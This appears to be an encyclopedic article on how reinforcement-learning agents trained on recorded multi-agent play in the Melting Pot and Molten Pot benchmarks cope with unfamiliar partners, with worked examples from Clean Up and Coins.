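# Zero-shot social generalisation from offline data: learning from recorded play and meeting unfamiliar partners

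## What is tested when an agent trained on recordings meets unfamiliar partners?

Zero-shot social generalisation from offline data is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to choose actions that bring it reward. The agent learns from a fixed set of recordings of a player in a game with certain partners, who may be allies, rivals or a bit of both. Researchers then stop the training, put the agent into the same game with partners who do not appear in the recordings, and measure how much reward it earns. The problem arises whenever a machine has to act among people or other machines and cannot practise with them first.

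Clean Up, a game in DeepMind's Melting Pot collection of multi-agent games, shows what can go wrong. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Seven players earn one point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly apples grow, and past a threshold they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but the cleaning action has a short range, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean and collects no apples while doing so.

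Suppose that all the recordings come from games with generous partners. One test situation in the suite has four such partners, pre-built programs that spend much of their time cleaning the river and do not react when their three visitors only eat. An agent that learns from these games has no incentive to leave the orchard, since the apples keep coming and a trip to the river only means eating fewer of them. Another situation in the suite keeps the same map, rules and rewards but puts four copies of the agent together with three free-riders, programs that eat and never clean. All seven players then stay in the orchard, nobody cleans the river, and the apples eventually run out.

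An agent that learned to clean dutifully among free-riders would also do poorly among generous partners, because it would waste effort on cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues note that the generous situation penalises players who fail to see that cleaning is unnecessary there. In game theory, a best response is the policy that earns the most against a particular set of partners. Staying in the orchard is the best response to the generous players but a poor response to the free-riders.

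### Policies, populations and scenarios

An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. This history matters because the agent has only partial observation of the game. In most Melting Pot games it sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows in front of it, one behind and five columns to either side. A player deep in the orchard may be unable to see who, if anyone, is at the river, and would have to infer it from how fast the apples grow back.

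Clean Up is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. All seven players want a clean river, but each would rather someone else cleaned it. Most situations in Melting Pot are mixed-motive, though it also contains games of pure conflict and games in which all players share one score. Mixed motives make an unfamiliar partner harder to deal with. When players share a score, the agent knows what its partner wants and is uncertain only about the partner's habits. In Clean Up, the agent also doesn't know whether a partner is willing to contribute at all.

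*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduced the terms that most work on the subject now uses. The substrate is everything in the game except the players, including the map, the objects and the rules for play and reward. The focal population is the agents under test, and the background population is the fixed, pre-built partners they meet. A scenario combines a substrate with one background population and specifies which places go to focal agents and which to background players. In Clean Up, the generous situation is one scenario, with three focal places out of seven, and the free-rider situation is another, with four. Because these scenarios differ in the number of focal places as well as in the character of the partners, a drop in score between them could not be attributed to the partners' character alone.

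### Why anyone would learn from a log

In reinforcement learning, an agent ordinarily acts, observes the outcome and adjusts its policy, over and over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the agent learns from a dataset that some behaviour policy, possibly unknown, has already collected. The learner cannot add to the dataset, and the new policy acts in the world only after its training is complete.

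People accept this severe restriction because live practice is often worse. Levine and colleagues note that collecting data is expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and that trial and error is dangerous in healthcare and driving. *RL Unplugged*, a benchmark of recorded play for single agents, cites ethical concerns as well as cost and safety. When the environment contains other people, some of the harm from a bad trial falls on them. For example, a program that learned to negotiate by making every kind of offer to real firms would harm some of those firms.

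The usual workaround is a simulator, but *Off-the-Grid MARL* (Formanek, Jeewa and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems with many agents, such as traffic, ride-sharing fleets, train networks and electricity grids, are probably harder to simulate than those with one. Many industrial systems do, however, record their own operation. *Molten Pot* (2026), the benchmark closest to the subject, starts from the same problem, that many of the settings where reinforcement learning could matter most are both social and short of data.

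Two kinds of policy produce the actions in a recording. The behaviour policy chose the actions of the focal player, whose role the learner will later take, and the background policies chose the actions of everyone else. A test with unfamiliar partners replaces the background policies. The behaviour policy's skill does not affect the definition, but it considerably affects what an algorithm can learn.

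### The problem stated formally

Write a scenario as $\sigma = (M, c, g)$, where $M$ is the substrate, $c$ marks which places belong to focal agents, and $g$ is the background population that fills the remaining places. Leibo and colleagues score a focal population by the average return over the $m$ focal places and leave out what the background players earn. For a single policy $\pi$ in every focal place, that score is

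$$J_\sigma(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i = 1} \mathbb{E}\left[R_i \mid \pi, g, M\right],$$

where $R_i$ is the return of the player in place $i$.

The learner trains a policy $\pi$ on a dataset $D$ recorded in a set of scenarios $S_{\text{train}}$, without interacting with the game. In the simplest case, each entry in $D$ holds a focal player's observation, action, reward and next observation. The experimenter then runs $\pi$ in a second set of scenarios, $S_{\text{test}}$, and averages $J_\sigma(\pi)$ over them. The two sets must not share any background population $g$, so that the test measures social generalisation.

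A new scenario can still contain familiar partners. In one Clean Up scenario, two "suspicious reciprocators", programs that clean only once at least three others are cleaning, join five focal players. In another, a single program with the same strategy joins six. An agent trained on recordings of the first and tested in the second would face a new scenario but a familiar kind of partner. Even the stricter condition, that test partners come from different populations, does not ensure that they behave differently. Two free-riders from separate training runs count as different populations and may behave almost identically. How much generalisation a test requires therefore depends on how differently the training and test partners behave.

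The difference between the two averages is the generalisation gap:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \tilde J(\pi; S_{\text{train}}) - \tilde J(\pi; S_{\text{test}}).$$

The tilde means that the scores are on a common scale. Subtracting raw scores means little because some partners leave more apples for everybody. Suppose a policy collects 90 apples per player with generous partners and 20 with free-riders, while a strong reference policy collects 100 and 25, and random play collects none in either scenario. The raw loss is 70 apples, but as a share of the reference policy's score, the policy falls only from 0.9 to 0.8, a gap of 0.1. Most of the raw loss came from the scarcity of apples among free-riders, which would have reduced any policy's score. Melting Pot rescales scores in roughly this way, though its reference policies are imperfect.

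A small gap between training and test scores does not necessarily mean that an agent performs well. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it is equally bad everywhere. An algorithm can also shrink its gap by doing worse in training while its test score stays the same. Kirk and colleagues recommend using the gap to supplement the test score, never to replace it.

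### New levels, new tasks and new partners

Researchers use "generalisation" for tests that withhold different things from the agent during training. Many withhold levels. In Procgen, a suite of video games with procedurally generated levels, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels and then score it on the full range. Other tests withhold the task and give the agent a new goal in a familiar world, as when a self-driving car receives a destination it has never driven to. In Clean Up, a new level would be a redrawn map, and a new task might reward clean water instead of apples. A test with new partners keeps the same map and reward but changes who the agent plays with.

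In *Melting Pot*, the blog post that announced the suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use the example of cars to distinguish changes in the physical environment, such as weather and lighting, from changes in the social environment, such as how other drivers behave. They consider social changes at least as important and much less studied.

Mathematically the line is thinner than the example suggests. From the point of view of one agent, its partners are part of the machinery that turns its actions into consequences. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, write this out for a single partner:

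$$P_g(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(s' \mid s, a, b)\, g(b \mid o).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a$ the agent's action, $b$ the partner's action, $o$ what the partner observes, and $s'$ the next state. The function $P$ contains the physics and the rules. A new level changes $P$ or the starting state, a new task changes the reward, and a new partner changes only $g$. The agent always experiences $P_g$ rather than $P$ alone, so a change in $g$ causes a partner shift, in which the same action in the same state can lead to a different next state.

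Kirk and colleagues accept that generalisation to new partners can be treated mathematically as a special case of generalisation to new environments. They still leave multi-agent work out of their survey because its methods tend to be quite different and exploit the fact that the variation comes from other players. In Clean Up, for example, the suspicious reciprocators clean if enough others do, and an agent that understands this can get them to clean. Because partners differ from levels in this way, results about new levels are only indirect evidence about new partners. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) found that offline algorithms did worse than online ones in environments absent from the training data, which is a reason to expect trouble with new partners too, though it doesn't establish how much.

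Holding out partners while keeping everything else fixed is also difficult. Jing and colleagues test unseen teammates and unseen kitchen layouts separately in a two-player cooking game, so that the two kinds of failure can be told apart. They also relay a criticism of earlier coordination tests, in which a low score could mean that the agent coordinated badly or only that the new partner had led it into situations it had never seen. Clean Up has the same problem. Recordings with generous partners may contain no episode in which the river is filthy, which would put a filthy river outside the support of the data, the set of situations and actions that the recordings contain. An agent placed among free-riders would then have to deal with an unfamiliar river state as well as unfamiliar partners.

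### What "zero-shot" permits and forbids

In a zero-shot test, the policy's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed once the agent meets its new partners. The agent also cannot have practised with those partners or trained on recordings of them. The experimenter may not use test scores to choose among training runs or settings, because that choice would use information about the test partners.

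The agent's weights stay fixed, but its policy takes the whole history of the episode as input, so it can still respond to how its partners behave. Some scenarios are nearly impossible to play well without doing this. In Clean Up, for example, the members of one background population alternate between eating for 200 steps and cleaning for 200, so for the first 200 steps they look exactly like free-riders. An agent that classified them only at the start would be wrong for the rest of the episode, whereas one that kept watching could adapt to their schedule and clean while they eat. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so if it needs to know, it has to infer this from what it observes.

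The boundary is the end of the episode. Jing and colleagues let an agent carry its history across several episodes with the same partner, again with fixed weights, and look for improvement from one episode to the next. This test is more lenient than one that starts afresh each episode, because the agent can use early failures to find out about its partner. Any comparison of scores from the two tests should mention this difference.

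"Zero-shot" means that the partners are new, but the game may be familiar. Melting Pot gives agents unlimited practice in the substrate before the test and withholds only the background players. An offline learner, by contrast, has seen only the parts of the substrate that appear in its recordings.

### Where the problem came from

Research on offline learning and research on unfamiliar partners developed separately. *D4RL*, by Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), and *RL Unplugged*, from the same year, gave researchers shared recordings for comparing offline algorithms, but only for agents that act alone. Melting Pot, released in 2021 with 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, tested agents with held-out partners but assumed that the agents trained through live practice. Its 2022 release grew to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Recordings of several agents existed by then, but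 researchers working on offline methods for teams had mostly generated their own for each paper, which made results hard to compare. In 2023 Formanek and colleagues published a shared collection for cooperative teams, and *Hokoff*, by Qu, Wang and colleagues, drew on the commercial game Honor of Kings. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) then brought more than 80 existing datasets into a common format. In the setting that Formanek and colleagues define, however, the algorithm trains the whole team together, so no member meets an unfamiliar partner. *Molten Pot*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, combines the two lines of work. It offers about a terabyte of recorded play from five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios, and one of its three settings separates the training scenarios from the test scenarios to isolate particular social changes.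 Claude Formanek, who had led the 2023 work on cooperative teams, introduced it in May 2026 at the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026). The announcement gave two examples of such changes, new roles for the players and new thresholds at which partners reciprocate.

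## How did tests with live practice hold partners out, and what did they find?

Melting Pot reserves its background population of players for the test, just as image recognition researchers test a program on pictures it has never trained on. Leibo and colleagues chose this design partly because it saves work. Building a new test for a lone agent can take as much work as building a new computer game, but in a game with several players, changing the partners creates a new test on an existing map.

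### From practice to test

A team that uses the suite first trains a population of agents in the substrate, for as long as it likes and by any method. The agents aren't told the rules and have to learn them by playing. During training, the team may show each agent the others' observations and rewards, but an agent that depends on this information will do badly in the test, which doesn't provide it. In the 2021 baseline experiments, each population had one agent for each player in the game, and the agents learned by playing one another for a billion steps. This is a form of self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself or with agents that are learning alongside it.

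The weights then stay fixed. For each test episode, the experimenter draws agents at random for the focal places, possibly the same agent more than once, and fills the remaining places with background players. Because the draw is random, a population cannot rely on a fixed division of labour. If one member of a Clean Up population does all the cleaning, nobody cleans in episodes where that member isn't drawn.

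Some scenarios check for this directly by putting copies of a single agent in every place. Leibo and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral question of what would happen if everyone behaved like that. In one of their games, players must keep two chemical cycles running. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several players, averaged 237.9 points in training but only 1.5 when copies of one agent filled every place. Some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

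Scenarios with strangers differ in who is in the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background players, which tests whether the group's habits hold up when a few outsiders join. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with an established population or defend themselves against it. Territory: Rooms, a nine-player game, has a scenario of each kind. Players start in separate rooms and earn points from the resources they claim, but they can also break into each other's rooms and knock each other out for the rest of the episode. The resident scenario puts one aggressive player among eight focal agents, and the visitor scenario puts one focal agent among eight aggressive players.

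### Making the background players

Designers also train the background players, or bots, with reinforcement learning. A designer starts with a behaviour, such as never cleaning the river, and looks for a reward that will produce it. This reward can differ from the game's own reward. In Capture the Flag, the designers gave bots one point for zapping an opponent, five for picking up the enemy flag and 25 for capturing it. Designers can also reward a bot for events in the game that a focal agent would have to infer from the picture on its screen, which makes the bot's task much easier.

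For behaviours too complicated for one reward, the designers trained a single network to pursue several simple goals on command and wrote a short script to switch between them. They used this method to make a Clean Up bot that cleans only when other players are cleaning. In other cases, they selected bots that already behaved as they wanted. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster if most of them are the same colour, and for the game's 2022 version Agapiou and colleagues selected the bots most inclined to plant green from a wider set.

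Commons Harvest: Partnership needed trustworthy bots, but its designers did not know how to train agents to trust each other. In this game, apples grow in rooms with two entrances, and two players can keep a room only if each guards one entrance and neither strips the trees. The designers penalised the bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned only to avoid the line, but as a result it guarded its own entrance and picked apples only on its own side, which looks trustworthy to a partner.

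Before using a bot, the designers ran it for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and rejected it if it did not behave as intended. Focal agents are unfamiliar to the bots too, so a bot may behave differently in the test than it did in these checks. To reduce this risk, the designers trained bots alongside some players likely to resemble future focal agents.

### Putting the scores on one scale

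To compare scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescale the mean focal return:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

Here $R$ is that return for the agents under test, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest mean returns that any agent in the comparison achieved in that scenario. The comparison includes two agents meant to mark the ends of the scale. One acts at random, and the other, called an exploiter, trains for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself, with the partners that the other agents are not allowed to train with.

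In Territory: Rooms, agents trained with A3C, an established general-purpose algorithm, earned 186.4 as residents, compared with 9.1 for random play and 203.8 for the exploiter, which gives a score of 0.91. As lone visitors they earned 27.3, compared with 1.8 for random play and 273.4 for the exploiter, which gives a score of 0.09. The exploiter earned ten times as much as the agents did when visiting, so the aggressive neighbours alone do not explain the agents' poor return.

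But exploiters do not always provide a good upper limit. In the Clean Up scenario with three free-riders, the exploiter earned nothing because it maximised its own return although somebody had to clean. The best return, 28.4, came from agents trained on the group's average reward, so it counts as a perfect score. In King of the Hill, a contest between two teams, one exploiter lost as heavily as random play (−990.4), while agents trained with an algorithm called V-MPO nearly drew (−3.2). The exploiter had faced strong opponents from the start, whereas in self-play the opponents improve along with the learner. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in the 2022 suite where an exploiter did no better than random play, and in five of them they had to substitute an exploiter trained with a different algorithm. They warn that when the exploiter fails, the other agents' scores look artificially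 high.

Random play can also distort the scale. In the game Coins, it earns a large negative return, which makes every trained agent look good by comparison, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one 2021 cooking scenario, a single focal agent joins three competent cooks. The random player mostly stayed out of the way, while some trained agents did not. Random play earned 247.8, A3C 252.2 and V-MPO only 161.5.

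### What the baseline experiments found

The 2021 experiments compared A3C, V-MPO and OPRE on all 21 substrates, with one training run per algorithm and substrate. V-MPO had the highest average test score, followed by OPRE and then A3C. In 2022, with more than twice as many substrates and three runs on each, a revised A3C, renamed ACB, came first, V-MPO second and OPRE last. Agapiou and colleagues think the order changed mainly because of a component that keeps large and small rewards on a similar scale during training. V-MPO already had it in 2021, but A3C got it only in 2022. If this explanation is right, the 2021 ranking had little to do with how well the algorithms cope with unfamiliar partners.

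Comparing training with test is more informative. The table gives the A3C agents' mean returns in four of the 2021 games, from Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | In training | Strangers in the minority | Strangers in the majority | Exploiter, strangers in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: Rooms | 236.3 | 186.4 | 27.3 | 273.4 |
| Pure Coordination | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 63.8 | 42.6 | 137.5 | 161.2 |
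| Clean Up | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.5 | 722.6 |

In Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, the agents earned more among strangers than they had in training. The four background players in this Clean Up scenario clean the river, which the A3C agents had never learned to do. Simply subtracting test reward from training reward would give a negative generalisation gap, even though the agents collected only about an eighth of what the exploiter did.

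The clearest failure in the table is in Pure Coordination, where players collect tokens of three colours and earn a reward when they meet someone who has collected the same colour. The reward is the same for all three colours. The A3C agents did almost as well as in training when one stranger joined seven of them. When a single agent joined seven strangers who all preferred the same colour, it earned 2.7, 1.1 or 1.6 depending on the colour, while the exploiters earned between 3.2 and 3.7. An agent that copied the others would have done about equally well in all three cases, so the A3C agents had apparently learned to favour certain colours more than to copy.

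Agapiou and colleagues found test scores close to random in several groups of games, including Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. Not all of these failures were due to unfamiliar partners. In the 2021 cooking games, every algorithm also scored zero in training, so the agents had never learned to cook with anyone.

These results come from small networks, with two layers for processing images and a memory of 128 units, and Agapiou and colleagues offered them only as a rough guide to what off-the-shelf methods could do. *marl-jax* (2023) reports a later rerun of some of the tests. Agents trained with IMPALA, the algorithm at the core of ACB, earned 65.9 in training on a game called Daycare and 0.9, 109.1, 0.2 and 154.6 in its four test scenarios. The test scores average 66.2, almost exactly the training score, so the average alone would suggest that new partners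 made no difference. Without exploiters, it is hard to tell whether the two scores near zero reflect poor play or partners with whom no agent could have earned much.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that eight of 23 teams later beat the best 2022 baseline on 51 new scenarios. However, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the top entries tended to score high in scenarios that did not call for cooperation. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) put an agent built on a language model directly into 30 of the test scenarios, without telling it what strategies its partners might follow. Other papers use the games but leave out the scenarios with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, trains and scores its agents only on the original games, so its high scores on Melting Pot are not evidence of social generalisation.

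### Strangers in purely cooperative games

A separate line of research studies unfamiliar partners who share one reward. Its older branch, ad hoc teamwork, dates back to at least 2010 and studies how an agent can join a team it has never trained with, such as how a robot can join an existing football team. The agent usually has to learn what its teammates can do while playing with them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) posed a stricter problem, in which several designers build agents for the same game without consulting each other, and the agents must then play together with fixed policies.

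Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle arbitrarily on one of the 1-point levers, and a second pair will probably settle on another. If a player from one pair is then matched with a player from the other, they have a one in nine chance of choosing the same lever, for an expected score of about 0.11. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both players can single out, but agents that maximise their score with their own training partner will never choose it.

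Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent maximises:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

$J$ is the pair's expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping any two of the nine equal levers. In each training episode, the method relabels the partner's game at random, so the pair cannot benefit from an arbitrary agreement. In the lever game, agents trained this way earned 0.9 both in training and with separately trained partners. Agents trained by ordinary self-play earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with separately trained partners.

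Arbitrary conventions also arise in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and help each other with a limited supply of hints. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play. No human partner would immediately understand this. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) shows the same effect in a miniature version of the game, using 30 self-play runs that differed only in their random starting points. Players from runs with different conventions failed to coordinate.

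*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores for the full game with three players, where the maximum is 25. Other-play agents scored 23.98 with partners from their own training run, 17.36 with partners from other runs of the same algorithm, and 12.18 in groups that included Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Off-belief learning, a method that stops agents from relying on conventions, scored 20.52, 20.41 and 13.10 in the same settings. Its score barely fell with partners from other runs, but fell by more than seven points with Clone Bot. Separately trained copies of one algorithm are therefore an easier test than groups that include Clone Bot. Hu and colleagues also assume that unfamiliar partners have themselves trained to play with strangers, which nobody can assume of Melting Pot's free-riders and aggressors.

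Carroll and colleagues tested agents with an unfamiliar partner that imitated human play. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for each soup they serve. They split recordings of about 16 games between people in each kitchen into two halves and trained an imitation of a human player on each half. One imitation served as a practice partner and the other as the test partner. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the test partner they struggled to match even a plain imitation of human play. Agents that had practised live with the first imitation did much better. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

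*OvercookedV2* (2025) described how a person can still easily disrupt such agents in the simplest of these kitchens. If the person leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they know every step needed to make more soup. The new partner has put the kitchen in a state the agents never saw in self-play. Training with many different partners helps in a familiar kitchen, but according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), methods that train in one kitchen still fail across 100 new layouts.

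### What a learner loses when it has only recordings

In all these self-play experiments, the agents could try different actions while learning. A Melting Pot agent, for example, can clean, free-ride or attack, and see how the agents it trains with respond. Leibo and colleagues point out that a population trained this way can do well in the test only if it has explored behaviour similar to that of the background players during training.

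An agent in the setting of *Molten Pot* has no such practice. Its recordings do show how some background players behave, which Melting Pot withholds, but only in response to the behaviour policy. The agent cannot find out how those players would have responded to anything else.

Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how recorded play can hide differences between partners. Two players who cooperate earn 3 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. One background population always cooperates. Another cooperates until somebody defects against one of its members, then defects against everyone for the rest of the episode. The best response to the first population is to defect all the time, while the best response to the second is probably to cooperate until shortly before the end. If the behaviour policy always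 cooperated, recordings of the two populations would look much the same, and no amount of training on them could teach an agent to tell the populations apart. An agent able to practise with these players could tell them apart by defecting once.

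## How are recorded scenarios divided so that the test partners are new?

Melting Pot can keep all its background players for the test because its agents train with one another. An offline benchmark has to put some background players into the recordings, so its designers must decide which players the agent learns from and which it meets only in the test. This choice largely determines how hard the test is.

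### Molten Pot's three settings

*Molten Pot* averages about nine scenarios for each of its five substrates. The whole Melting Pot suite averages about five per substrate, based on the software totals given by Leibo and colleagues. Having many scenarios on one map lets the designers change the partners while keeping the map and rules the same.

A terabyte of recordings may contain less play than its size suggests. In most Melting Pot games, an agent sees a colour picture of 88 by 88 pixels at each step, which takes up about 23 kilobytes uncompressed. If *Molten Pot* stores its pictures uncompressed, a terabyte holds about 43 million of them, or roughly 900,000 per scenario. Compression would raise both figures. By comparison, the datasets in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contain about 10 million steps for each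 of ten training scenarios in a game called Connector, and about 50 million for each of five in another called SMAX.

The skill of the recorded players matters too. *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives examples in which an algorithm's performance depends closely on its dataset. The Connector recordings come from an agent saved at 50 points during its training, with 160 runs of 1,280 steps for each saved version, so they should include both clumsy and skilful play. Scenarios need a similar mix of skill to be comparable. If experts played with the generous partners and beginners with the free-riders, a learner might do badly among free-riders simply because its examples were poor.

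*Molten Pot* uses its recordings in three settings. Write $D_\sigma$ for the recordings made in scenario $\sigma$, and $S$ for all the scenarios of one substrate. The settings are then:

| | Training data | Test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | $D_\sigma$ for a single scenario | the same scenario $\sigma$ |
| Setting 2 | $D_\sigma$ for every $\sigma$ in $S$, pooled | the scenarios in $S$ |
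| Setting 3 | $D_\sigma$ for every $\sigma$ in $S_{\text{train}}$ | $S_{\text{test}}$, which shares no scenario with $S_{\text{train}}$ |

Setting 1 uses the same background population in the recordings and the test, so an algorithm that does badly there has failed to learn the game from them.

In Setting 2, one policy must play with all the partners on a substrate, without labels identifying them. A pool of Clean Up recordings, for instance, would contain episodes with altruists and episodes with free-riders, and the opening view of the orchard could be the same in both. The agent has seen every kind of partner before, but it must infer from their behaviour which kind is present.

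Setting 3 is the zero-shot test and has a separate split for each social change. Mediratta and colleagues had already divided offline data in a similar way outside social games. They trained on some Procgen levels, or some instructions for a simulated shopping website, and tested on others.

An agent can do badly in Setting 3 because its partners are new, because it never learned the game, or because it cannot tell its partners apart. A researcher could separate these causes by testing three policies in the same scenario. The first would train on that scenario's recordings alone, the second on the full pool, and the third on the pool without that scenario. The drop in performance from the first policy to the second would measure the effect of having to recognise the partner, and the drop from the second to the third would measure the effect of never having seen that partner. Removing a scenario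 also removes data, so the researcher would have to replace that data with extra recordings from the remaining scenarios.

### Role changes and reciprocity thresholds

The two social shifts that the Cooperative AI Foundation named in its announcement both have a background in Melting Pot.

Agapiou and colleagues added roles to the suite in 2022 so that players in one game could differ in what they observe and which actions they can take. Roles can also determine a player's rewards. In Allelopathic Harvest, by default, eight players prefer red berries and eight prefer green. Players get 2 points for a berry of their preferred colour and 1 for any other.

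A role change can therefore mean more than a change of partner. If an agent learns from recordings of a player who prefers red and then has to play as one who prefers green, its own reward has changed, so it faces a new task. If only its partners' roles change, it faces a partner shift. People also use "role" more loosely, for example when an agent moves from the majority in a group to the minority. Results on role changes are hard to interpret without knowing which of these the test involved.

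A reciprocity threshold is the amount of cooperation a partner must see before it cooperates too. For a partner that starts out cooperative, it is the amount of bad behaviour the partner tolerates before it retaliates.

### A worked split in Clean Up

The following split is constructed for illustration from the nine Clean Up scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe, and does not come from *Molten Pot*. The scenarios are:

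| Scenario | Focal players | Background players | What the background players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | Spend much of their time cleaning, whatever the others do |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Never clean |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Alternate every 200 steps, cleaning first |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Alternate every 200 steps, eating first |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others do |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others do |
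| 6 | 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least three others do |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | Follow the same strategy as in 5 and 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | Like 4, but starts by cleaning for at least 200 steps |

To isolate the effect of the bots' behaviour, an experimenter has to choose scenarios with the same numbers of focal and background players, either from scenarios 0, 2 and 3 or from scenarios 4, 6 and 8. With the second group, the experimenter could test reciprocity thresholds by training the agent on recordings from scenarios 4 and 8, where the bot waits for two cleaners, and testing it in scenario 6, where the bot waits for three. The training data would exclude scenarios 5 and 7 because their bots use the same strategy as the bot in scenario 6.

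If $k$ is the number of other players who are cleaning, a simplified version of the bot's rule is

$$P(\text{bot cleans} \mid k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } k < \tau \end{cases}$$

with $\tau = 2$ in scenario 4 and $\tau = 3$ in scenario 6. The two bots differ only when exactly two others are cleaning. The real bots are less tidy, since they seem to carry on cleaning for a while once they have started.

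Suppose the recordings from scenario 4 show good play. Two focal players go to the river, the bot joins them, and one focal player returns to the orchard. Agapiou and colleagues explain that apples grow fastest with two cleaners, so one focal player and the bot are enough to clean the river.

If the trained agents send two cleaners in scenario 6, the bot stays in the orchard and eats. This is a fairly mild failure, because the two focal cleaners still keep the apples growing at full speed. If everyone in the orchard takes an equal share of the crop, the five focal players there in scenario 4 get all of it, while the four in scenario 6 get four fifths and the bot gets the rest. The focal score therefore falls by a fifth, and it would fall further if one of the cleaners went back to the orchard without checking that the bot had arrived.

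The test is much easier in the opposite direction. Agents that learn from scenario 6 to send three cleaners will also meet the threshold of a bot that requires only two. They could do well in scenario 4 without learning anything about thresholds, so a small generalisation gap here would be weak evidence of social skill.

In the example's recordings, each focal player's partners are one bot and five other focal players that follow the behaviour policy. In the test, copies of the newly trained agent take all six focal places, so each agent's five focal partners change as well as the bot. Focal partners change in this way in every scenario with several focal places if the trained agent fills them all, even in Setting 1, where the background population is fixed. An experimenter who still has the behaviour policy can check how much this matters by putting the trained agent in one focal place and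 the behaviour policy in the other five.

Scenario 7 would need checking before use. According to its description, at least three focal players have to clean to get the bots started, but the scenario has only two focal places. Either the description or the stated threshold seems to be wrong, which is a good reason to measure what bots do before dividing them.

### The same kind of shift with one partner

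Coins avoids the complication with multiple focal players because it has only two players, one of them a bot. Each player has a colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. In four of the scenarios, the bot collects only its own colour until the agent takes too many of the bot's coins, and then it retaliates. The scenarios vary both the trigger and the form of retaliation:

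| Trigger | Bot collects all coins | Bot targets the agent's coins, then collects all coins |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes three of the bot's coins within 150 steps | Scenario 1: 150 steps | Scenario 3: 75 steps, then 75 |
| Agent takes one of the bot's coins | Scenario 2: 100 steps | Scenario 4: 50 steps, then 50 |

Training on scenario 1 and testing on scenario 3 changes the form of retaliation but keeps its trigger and total length the same. Testing on scenario 2 instead changes the threshold, but also shortens the punishment. An experimenter could also train on scenarios 1 to 3 and test on scenario 4, which combines a trigger and a form of retaliation that the agent has seen only separately.

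Agapiou and colleagues advise collecting only coins of one's own colour with all four bots. Under the published rule, however, an agent could take two of the generous bot's coins in every 150 steps without being punished. If an agent learned this habit from recordings of scenario 1 and continued it in scenario 2, the bot there would spend at least about two thirds of its time retaliating. An agent that learned from the harsh bot to take only its own colour would miss only a few free coins with the generous one. As in Clean Up, moving from a lenient partner to a stricter one is harder than the reverse.

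### How test partners leak into training

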